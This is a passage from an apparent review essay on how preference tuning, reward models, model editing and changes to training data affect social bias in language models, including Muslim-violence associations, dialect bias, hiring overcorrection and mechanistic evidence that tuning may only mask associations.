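When the prompt named the religion, about 3% of completions about Muslims were violent, compared with 66% in GPT-3. This is a large reduction, even if GPT-3's figure included many cases that the stricter rules would exclude. When the prompt used common names instead, the rate for Muslims rose to roughly 11%.

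Names raised the rate of violent completions for every religion, though. "Ayman Elamin walked into a" sounds like the start of a crime report, and so does the same sentence with a Christian name. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* suggests that the prompts naming a religion produced too little violence for differences to show. If so, tuning made violence rare without changing which group the model linked to it, as in the second row of the invented example about Ahmed and Adam. The types of crime fit this explanation. Armed robbery was about equally common for all three religions, but all 8 completions with bombs and all 13 with terrorism were about Muslims.

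A famous name sometimes led the model to write about what the person was known for. It wrote that an NBC correspondent walked into a newspaper office and introduced himself to the receptionist, but it also wrote that an Al Jazeera journalist carried a bomb into a hospital in Gaza.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, extended the comparison to ChatGPT. When prompts used common names, ChatGPT produced violent completions at a rate similar to InstructGPT's. When prompts named the religion, its bias against Muslims was much stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's. Part of the improvement that tuning had produced for group labels was therefore lost as OpenAI developed its models further. Neither study tested GPT-3 on the prompts with common names, so tuning may have reduced violent completions for those prompts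 too, but by less.

### Dialect in Llama 3 and Mistral

Hofmann and colleagues found that language models respond differently to text that names Black Americans than to text that quotes their dialect. *Aligning to What?* tested whether human feedback causes this gap by tuning Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, then measuring which adjectives the model associated with each of two dialects. The base model linked both very bad and very good traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Associations with the names of racial groups shifted more easily, but those measurements were noisy because there were so few names to test.

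Results were similar with another base model (Mistral), with three rounds of training instead of one, and with two other preference datasets. SFT before DPO made the model's associations even harder to shift. The average change in one set of trait scores fell from 0.175 without SFT to 0.053 with it. SFT had the opposite effect on the regard gap in Llama 13B, so it does not consistently fix or worsen bias.

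The preference data in these runs mostly concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, and hardly any of it could have taught the model how to judge a speaker of African American English. Translating all the data into the dialect changed the scores somewhat more than using a half-translated mixture, but the overall pattern remained. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews such work and describes a similar split in other studies, including one from 2025 in which further preference optimisation reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

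### Bias in the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model too, so it can bring its own skew into the tuning. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined 27 models that can score answers, 16 of them dedicated reward models. Each item in one of their tests has a short context with two sensible continuations, one that follows a stereotype and one that goes against it. The figures below, converted from log-odds, are for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model:

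| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Prefers the continuation against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the reverse for either. For race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred the reverse. The religion result is less certain because 78 pairs are too few to rule out chance for most models.

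The difference may come from what developers have worked on. Reward models that rank higher on a standard benchmark are better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes. But this link disappears among reward models built on the same family of base models, so the base model may matter more than the preference data. If so, a skew from pretraining can affect tuning twice, through the model being tuned and through the reward model that scores its outputs.

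A reward model can also avoid stereotypes too strongly. InternLM2-7B, which avoided racial stereotypes most strongly of the five models examined in depth, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a sensible stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This rate fell to about 13% when the prompt asked for a continuation, so the prompt format may partly explain the preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not tune any language models with these reward models, and their test did not measure fear or pity.

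Other studies have also found bias in reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective isn't enough to correct this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) shows that translating answers into African American Language can reverse a reward model's preference between them, even when the better answer is a refusal to promote discrimination. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models systematically devalue references to minority groups. A language model tuned with these reward models might learn to mention such groups less, which would improve its scores on most bias tests without improving how it portrays them.

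### Evidence that tuning works

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) is the strongest evidence that tuned models treat users fairly in ordinary use. It examined how ChatGPT's replies change with the user's name, across millions of real requests. To protect users' privacy, GPT-4o read the chats and judged whether differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. It identified such stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. Answer quality was the same whatever gender or race the name suggested.

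OpenAI's study used real requests, which few of the other studies did. But it compared responses to users with different names, so it would miss a stereotype that all users received, such as stories in which every burglar is called Ahmed. The rating model agreed with people more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity, where it also found fewer stereotypes and may have missed some. "Write a story" produced stereotypes more often than any other request tested, which fits the idea that skew shows most when a prompt leaves the topic open. OpenAI gives no figures for the same models before preference tuning, so the study doesn't show how much tuning contributed to the low rate of stereotypes.

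Training on preference pairs designed to target a particular bias can largely remove it. *BA-DPO* (2026) started with a small model that signed 96% of its answers with a woman's name and 99% with a name associated with Black people. The researchers took 2,659 of its signed answers and made pairs that differed only in the gender or race suggested by the first name. They included each pair in both orders, so that neither name was preferred overall, and adjusted the DPO formula to aim for a chosen rate. Afterwards the model used women's names 50% of the time and names associated with Black people 47% of the time. It also came fairly close to targets of 30% and 70%.

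The formula predicts this result when someone supplies the missing comparisons. The task was very narrow, though, since signing a letter with a Black name is different from writing well about a Black character.

Improvements can also spread beyond the group in the training data. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tuned three models to reduce gender bias, then tested them on nine attributes. Accuracy rose on all nine, by an average of 14.52% for Mistral 7B, 7.56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.69% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These averages combine questions with different contexts, so accuracy could still have fallen in some contexts. Some of the improvement may also come from models giving more answers in a valid format.

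DPO isn't always the best way to use such data. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with SFT on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that describe people in various jobs as both assertive and caring. The result is in its subtitle, "Preference Learning Fails, Supervision Succeeds". SFT has an advantage when correcting a bias requires a particular mix of words, because it shows the model exactly what to write. This result doesn't contradict the damage in Llama 13B, because the SFT examples there were not written to correct anything.

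### When tuned models favour minority groups

Tuning can also push a model past equal treatment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models make hiring decisions in 177 occupations, using invented candidates whose qualifications and demographic traits were stated in full. Ten pairs of models allowed a direct comparison of the base and tuned versions. The percentages below, worked out from the reported effects, show how much more or less often the models chose a candidate than an otherwise identical one from the comparison group:

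| | Base models | Tuned models | Size of effect after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | 5.0 times |
| Black, compared with White | +2% | +10% | 5.1 times |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | 2.5 times |
| Weight given to qualifications | | | 3.4 to 4.5 times |

In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, so the tuned models reverse the usual direction of racial discrimination.

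The base models hardly responded to qualifications (last row of the table), which suggests that they were choosing almost at random. Any preference would look small in such a model. Tuning made the models more sensitive to everything in a candidate's profile. Compared with the effect of qualifications, the effects of gender and race grew only slightly more, and the disability penalty grew less. Disability therefore counted for less relative to qualifications after tuning, even though the penalty was larger in absolute terms.

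Wang and colleagues connect the difference between groups to the tuning data. Among 110,295 safety examples used for Olmo 3, similar shares mention disability (4.6%), race (5.1%) and gender (5.8%). But examples that argue for a group's equality are 40% rarer for disability than for race, and 34% rarer than for gender. This is consistent with tuning helping the groups that the data covers, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern.

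*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The paper suggests overcorrection by safety training as one possible explanation, but couldn't confirm it without testing the base models.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) followed one model family, OLMo 3, through each stage of tuning, and its hiring test gave a different result for race. The base model slightly favoured Black applicants, but this advantage disappeared after SFT and didn't return. Age bias worsened during SFT and hardly changed during DPO. So tuning doesn't always cause overcorrection on race, and whether it does may depend on how a test presents the candidates.

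A model can favour a group overall and still reproduce stereotypes about it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also used OLMo 3, and tested whether it treated people in various jobs as women. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But the base model's gender stereotypes about jobs persisted. If the odds rose 3.14-fold for every job, the share of women would rise from 50% to 76% in a job that the base model split evenly, but only from 5% to 14% in one that it gave mostly to men.

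As in Thaler and colleagues' study of an earlier OLMo, the tuning data doesn't obviously explain the shift, since female words outnumbered male ones in the SFT data by only 7.7%. Tuning may strengthen slight leanings that the model already has. In Vo and colleagues' test of arbitrary choices, biased answers also became more common at every stage of tuning.

A similar combination is possible for affective skew. A model could select more Muslim job applicants than equally qualified Christian ones and still make most of the bombers Muslim when it writes thrillers. None of the hiring studies tested both hiring decisions and fiction.

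### What developers test for

Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading tuned models and found that the bias benchmarks consistently covered differences between men and women but rarely covered gender-diverse people. Some developers reported no bias tests at all. Only the documentation for Claude described a check for bias in the preferences themselves.

Recent system cards, developers' reports on a model's tests, are more detailed but still narrow. Two Anthropic cards, one from June 2026, list the same three tests of bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). The emphasis on politics is deliberate, since Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias in terms of even-handedness.

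Of these, only BBQ concerns stereotypes about social groups. Its multiple-choice questions ask, for example, which of two people did something wrong, and the correct answer is "unknown" when the text doesn't give enough information. This is a sensible test of whether a model jumps to conclusions, but a model can learn to recognise such questions, and the scoring method doesn't work for open-ended writing, such as a story about a man named Ahmed.

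OpenAI said in 2024 that its test with users' names had become part of its standard evaluations. The test includes stories, so only a small change would be needed to measure affective skew. Testers would keep the user's name fixed, vary the main character's name, and record who commits the crimes and who suffers.

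## What happens to the associations inside the model

A model can give the same polite answer whether it has lost an association or still has it but doesn't show it. Outputs alone are weak evidence of masking, so researchers also examine the calculations that produce them.

### Reading and altering activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in every layer (Llama 3 8B has 32). Activations depend on the text, so "black" has different activations in a sentence about paint than in one about voters. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every text.

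Probes only read activations, so researchers test whether the model uses what a probe finds by altering the activations. In activation patching, they save activations from one text and insert them while the model processes another. In steering, they change activations to push the output in a chosen direction, for example by strengthening those that represent race. In ablation, they switch some activations off. Unlike model editing, which changes the weights, these methods affect the model only while researchers apply them.

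### Black as a race and black as a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. The indirect prompts gave the model two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The explicit prompts asked how much it agreed that black is more related to revolvers and white to wallets. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence and guilt.

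The base model gave biased answers to 49.6% of the explicit prompts, and the tuned model to 8.13%. On the indirect prompts, where 50% is neutral, the base model linked "black" with the bad word 64.1% of the time and the tuned model did so 91.4% of the time. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the tuned model linked the Black names with the bad words 38.5% of the time, so it gave those words to the white names more often.

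Tuning may have raised the score to 91.4% by making the model more consistent, without strengthening the association. The researchers had the models always give their most likely answer, so even a slight leaning could produce a high score. Base models are also worse at following instructions, and random mistakes pull the score towards 50%. Tuning had a similarly general effect when it made models more sensitive to everything in a job candidate's profile.

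To look for a cause inside the model, Sun and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and used activation patching:

1. Run an indirect prompt and save the activations for "black" and "white".
2. Ask the model whether the word "something" refers to a race or a colour.
3. Replace the activations for "something" with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the probabilities of the answers "race" and "color" change.

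The score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over the layers the activations came from. A positive score means the activations represent a colour more than a race.

| Source of the activations | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in an indirect prompt | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
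| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the tuned model, the ambiguous words scored almost exactly the same as words the prompt defined as colours. Sun and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that this training has no effect when the model doesn't represent "black" as a race.

They also conclude that the base model represented both meanings. The table gives little support for this, because the base model's scores hardly differ even between names and colours. The model may just have been bad at answering the question. A second method, which has a model describe its own activations in words, also found a difference. On indirect prompts, the tuned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. But the number also fell by 60% on explicit prompts, where tuning had made the 70B model much less biased.

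Using the 8B model is also a problem because its tuned version gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts. The theory is meant to explain why protection against bias is absent, but this model had much less of that protection.

Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether the model's answers depend on reading "black" and "white" as races or as colours. They saved the activations for the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the indirect prompts. Bias in the tuned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between black and weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%, and the link with guilt fell least, from 100% to 82.5%. Inserting the activations in early layers reduced bias most, and doing so after layer 18 had little or no effect.

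Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers used 431 examples in which the model had to interpret an ambiguous "black" or "white" as a race. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, indirect bias fell to 42.3% and explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. However, some of the example answers discussed unequal treatment in the workplace, so they may have taught the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of the two words.

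### Does the test measure racial bias?

If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with Black people. Many guns are black, and English has long used the colour for bad moods and bad deeds. The tuned 70B model scored 93.6% when the prompt told it to consider the words purely as colours, about the same as without that instruction. One would expect this result if the test mostly measured associations with colours.

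Sun and colleagues reply that they judge bias from the perceiver's side, so they count any association that someone could plausibly take as racial. That is a reasonable standard for offence, since a reader who sees "black: guilty" can't know which meaning of "black" produced it. But it doesn't help establish whether an association with Black people survived tuning.

The steering result shows that the meaning the model represents affects its answers, at least in the 8B model, but it doesn't show why. The researchers' explanation is that the model has a racial association and suppresses it once it represents race. Another explanation is that the bad words were linked to the colour all along, so the link weakens when the model stops representing a colour. Both predict a fall. The remaining 71.2% could likewise come from a racial association or from traces of the colour meaning. The researchers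 also didn't run a control with unrelated activations inserted, so some of the fall could be due to disruption, which would push the answers towards 50%.

A better test would use terms with only one meaning, such as "African American" and "European American", and compare the base and tuned versions. The result for names suggests the 70B model might do well on it.

The colour objection doesn't apply to the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, because a tweet in African American English doesn't have to contain the word "black". But a failure to represent race might still explain their results. Researchers could test this by patching activations from the dialect tweets into a question about the writer's race. If the tuned model represents the writer as Black and still produces "lazy", a failure to represent race can't explain the result.

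### How DPO reduces toxic text

Researchers have studied the internal effects of preference tuning in more detail for toxic language, such as insults and swearing, than for skewed portrayals. Toxicity is a related case, because models learn it from pretraining text and developers try to tune it away. But findings about toxicity may not hold for skewed portrayals, because toxicity usually shows in the words themselves, while a story that makes Ahmed the burglar may contain no offensive words.

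Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for the neurons whose contributions matched it most closely. One promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting another neuron's contribution from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies.

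They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic neurons' contributions had barely changed, but the neurons were less active because small changes spread over earlier layers had moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger these neurons. Lee and colleagues conclude that the capabilities the model learned in pretraining "are not removed, but rather bypassed".

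This looks like masking, mainly because the toxic neurons affected the output before tuning and were less active afterwards. Their survival is weaker evidence, since DPO barely changed any of the model's weights, as expected from a method that penalises moving away from the reference model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the quieting of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They copied these neurons' activations from a DPO-tuned model into the untuned one and changed nothing else. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

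The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this kind. A little over half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic text, and the others moved it towards such text. Part of the reduction came from DPO making neurons that work against toxicity more active. When the researchers copied over all the helpful shifts, toxicity fell more than it did under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

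Lee also co-wrote this second paper, and both papers conclude that the tuned model keeps its toxic capabilities. Yang and colleagues call them "merely thinly masked". But their results fit that description less well than the earlier results did, because a mask suggests an intact association underneath, and they found slight changes throughout the network, some of which actively favour harmless text.

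Findings about DPO may not hold for other preference-tuning methods. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three small models and trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. DPO made the answers harder for the probes to tell apart in Llama and Qwen, KTO made them easier, and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, changed little. These models had already been through instruction tuning, and the preferences concerned general answer quality, so the study doesn't show what the first round of tuning does to a base model's associations.

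Later training can bring back behaviour that preference tuning had suppressed. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to change the model's internal representations directly. Its method trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, and trains the language model to make the classifier fail. In a small GPT-2 model, toxicity on the test set fell to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for direct preference optimization (DPO).

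Erasing affective skew this way would be harder. A model can lose a swear word without much harm, but it must keep the link between the Rohingya and persecution to answer factual questions. It isn't clear which activations researchers should make indistinguishable to keep that link out of unrelated stories.

### A "Black" feature in Gemma

The study of model internals that comes closest to examining affective skew concerns medical text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable topic. They ran hospital discharge notes through two tuned Gemma 2 models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

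In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African American" and to some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. In the smaller model, it also responded to incarceration, gunshot wounds, fights with the police and cocaine. The larger model had similar associations.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients were likely to become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning, so a doctor reading it wouldn't have noticed the effect.

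This is the threat pattern, found in models that had already been tuned. However, a feature that responds to both Black identity and gunshot wounds may partly represent violence itself, so strengthening it could raise the predicted risk directly, without the model inferring anything from race. But a single feature responding to both is already a sign that the model associates them.

The feature was much less useful for removing bias. When the smaller model wrote invented case histories of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling it to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off all the features the researchers had linked to race hardly changed the answers in more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of cocaine abuse in a real patient's notes. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap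 between Black and white patients in four of five such tests. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex notes, race is spread across many features and mixed with medical information.

### Editing stereotypes out of the weights

D'Souza's *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. A probe could distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using a small group of neurons, but switching these neurons off barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. Either the models don't rely on those neurons, or other neurons serve the same function.

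Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, change the weights without first finding the exact neurons responsible. They train small helper networks to adjust weights in a few layers until the model gives a stereotypical sentence and its opposite the same probability. A second training goal is meant to protect the model's language ability, which they measure by how often it prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

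| Type of bias | Prefers the stereotype, before | After | Loss of language ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.3% | 49.2% | 13.4 points |
| Race | 65.0% | 53.5% | 11.8 points |
| Religion | 60.9% | 51.1% | 10.0 points |

The stereotype scores are close to the ideal of 50%, but Xu and colleagues' phrase "little to no impact" understates the damage to this model. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions also fell, from 70.0% to 65.2%. The damage was smaller elsewhere, and editing religious bias in Mistral 7B did almost none. The tests used only single sentences, so they don't show whether an edited model would write different stories.

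*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested this method and three others on ten models, using pairs of sentences in which the second continues the first. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of its runs, more often than the other methods, but its results varied most. On a score that combines bias with language ability, the four methods significantly improved the result for the targeted type of bias in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened it for another type in 31.5% of checks. Edits aimed at other types of bias affected religion most, though its scores are less reliable because they rest on few examples.

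Debiasing can also have helpful side effects. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, a 2026 study of small models related to BERT, targeted only gender and race, but scores for religion, nationality and other categories also changed, mostly for the better.

In the same 2026 study, BERT's overall stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, where 50 is neutral. A smaller model's score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which is slightly biased against stereotypes.

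These mixed results would make sense if models store associations with different groups in overlapping ways. An edit meant to change a model's associations with Muslims might then also change how it writes about Arabs, refugees or religion in general, for better or worse.

### How far this supports masking

The internal evidence for masking is fairly good for toxicity in small models tuned with DPO, but at best suggestive for associations with social groups. Ahsan and Wallace show that tuned models can still link Black patients with violence. The features they used came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so the link may predate the tuning. But they didn't repeat the belligerence test on the base model, so tuning could have weakened the link, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Sun and colleagues did compare base and tuned models, but they used a word whose second meaning could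 explain the result.

A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could find the features that respond to mentions of Muslims in a base model and its tuned version, strengthen them by the same amount in both, and have each model write stories from prompts that leave the topic open. They would then count how often the Muslim characters are attackers, victims or neither. If the tuned model normally wrote few Muslim attackers but wrote as many as the base model once the features were strengthened, that would be good evidence that tuning had only masked the association. If it still wrote far fewer than the base model, tuning had probably weakened the association itself.

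## Changing the training text instead

Preference tuning and model editing both start with a model that has already learned from its training text. If developers changed the text first, the model might never learn the skew. They could remove harmful text, rewrite it, add better text, or keep it so that the model learns to recognise it. Trhlik and colleagues made small models less biased by changing their training text, so the approach can work. But it has drawbacks, some of which affect the groups that developers want to help.

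### Removing toxic text

Developers usually filter training text for toxicity, not for skew. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how this filtering affects a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on C4 and three others on C4 after a toxicity classifier had removed documents, using a stricter threshold each time. Each model then generated 25 continuations for every prompt in a large set.

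| Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Loss on non-toxic text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. In toxic text, the most heavily filtered model typically assigned the right token about 41% as much probability as the unfiltered model did, compared with 84% in non-toxic text. Most of the benefit came from removing the first 15% of documents.

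The filter is meant to make the model worse at predicting insults, but it also raised loss unevenly on harmless Wikipedia sentences. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered model did worse on text about the women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss was already higher on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

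In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace this unevenness to the labeled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Labelers often mistake African American English for toxic language, and many toxic comments do attack minorities. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to treat the dialect, or a word like "gay" or "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues' most filtered model still produced some texts that the classifier called toxic, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay".

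Xu and colleagues tried four ways of detoxifying GPT-2. Only one changed the training text, by continuing training on non-toxic comments. The other three intervened as the model generated text. One of those three made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 2.1 times higher on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times higher on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

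Filtering did benefit speakers of the dialect. Human raters judged 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations of African American English tweets to be toxic, compared with 2% of the most heavily filtered model's. The size of that drop is uncertain because they judged only 100 continuations per model.

These models are now old, but the filters still have the same fault. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list behind C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Its rates across all sentences about each group would be lower. The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or harmful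 in how they represent people.

Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. Many of the 500 were chosen because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Filtering training text to reduce affective skew risks leaving a model with less information about a group without making its portrayal of that group fairer. Where OLMo lacked information about rarer cultures, it substituted clothes and food from other cultures. A model trained on little ordinary text about transgender people might similarly rely on news about attacks and court cases.

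### Swapping one group for another

Rewriting keeps the text but changes which group it describes. In the earlier invented example, violence appeared in 30% of sentences about group A and 5% of those about group B. If a program randomly reassigned the group in every sentence, the rate would be about 5.2% for both, and next-token prediction would no longer reward linking A with violence.

Simple programs that swap words from a list make mistakes such as "him friends cheek", so Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a model to do the rewriting. They paid 524 people to produce 98,583 examples in which a word such as "lady" was changed to refer to another gender, race or age, along with every word that depended on it. They then used the model to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changing one such word at random in each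 stretch of 256 tokens. The new text replaced the old, so the collection stayed the same size.

The results below are for two models that Qian and colleagues trained from scratch on 16 gigabytes of text:

| Measure | Original text | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of gender terms that the model treats differently | 36.1% | 19.9% |
| Pairs of race terms that it treats differently | 27.3% | 23.8% |
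| Word association tests with a significant bias | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| Prefers the stereotype, gender (50% is neutral) | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Prefers the stereotype, race | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Prefers the stereotype, age | 50.6% | 63.2% |

Swapping helped most with gender and did little for race. With ten times as much text, the model trained on swapped text preferred racial stereotypes more often (57.6%) than the original RoBERTa did (53.9%). One likely reason is that gendered words such as "he" and "she" are much more common in English than words about race, so a program that changes one word per stretch of text will rarely change one about race. Only 14.7% of the human-written examples concerned race or ethnicity, and none concerned religion. Accuracy on six ordinary language tasks hardly changed.

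The main drawback of the swap is that it falsifies history. One passage in the data explains that Queen Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, had to live with her mother because of social convention. After the swap, King Victor has to live with his mother because he is an unmarried young man. King Victor never existed, but the more serious error is that the convention applied to women, so the rewritten passage loses a true fact about how society treated them.

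The same operation on an article about the Rohingya would replace them with peoples who never suffered the persecution it describes, and a model trained on the result might no longer identify the Rohingya as the people who fled Myanmar. Qian and colleagues accept that their method weakens every association, harmful or not, and suggest training the rewriting model not to change references to real people. Limiting swaps to fiction would also avoid most of the damage, and fiction is where it matters most that a model learns a burglar can have any name. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) continues the work on swapping but deals only with gender.

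### Choosing other sources

Developers can also change the mix of documents without editing any of them. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, training on healthcare text instead of web text made models write more neutrally about ethnic groups. Models trained on FineWeb, one of the study's two web collections, tended to write more positively than Wikipedia about every ethnic group. Most of the study's models wrote less negatively than Wikipedia about Hispanic and Latino Americans, whichever collection they were trained on, so the choice of text seems to have changed the general tone more than the differences between groups.

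A second test looked for bias in a medical task. The researchers took exam cases about patients in pain, ended them with "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed", and measured the probability of nine opioids. They then added the patient's ethnicity and counted the opioids whose probability changed significantly. These are the counts for American Indian or Alaska Native patients:

| Model design | Trained on healthcare text | Trained on FineWeb |
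|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 more likely, 4 less likely | 9 less likely |
| Llama | 9 more likely | 8 more likely |
| Mistral | 6 more likely | 3 less likely |

Across ethnic groups, the healthcare models had the strongest tendency to make painkillers more likely when the prompt named an ethnicity, so a neutral tone didn't guarantee equal treatment. Model design mattered as much as the text, since GPT-2 and Llama moved in opposite directions when trained on the same collections. The counts don't show how large the changes were. The models were also small, with fewer than 180 million parameters, and one prescribed an antibiotic for sudden chest pain.

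### Adding text by the group itself

If filters remove people's writing about their own lives, developers could put some back. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of doing this for LGBTQ people. They first asked 295 LGBTQ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity they name. A model is neutral if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ people in half of the pairs.

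Felkner and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, on about 4.1 million sentences of American news about LGBTQ issues, and separately on a similar amount of text from tweets. Both collections reduced bias somewhat, and the tweets generally reduced it more. The researchers conclude that text written by members of a community reduces bias more than text that outsiders write about that community.

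That may be right, but the tweets differed from the news in more than who wrote them. The researchers found the tweets largely through campaign hashtags, such as those against bills restricting transgender rights. Many of the people tweeting must have been arguing directly against the stereotypes in the test, and some were presumably supporters who aren't LGBTQ themselves. A collection of everyday posts by LGBTQ people about work, cooking or football would separate the effect of who is writing from the effect of what they argue. It would also be closer to the remedy for affective skew, which is a wider range of topics.

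### Portrayals of AI in pretraining text

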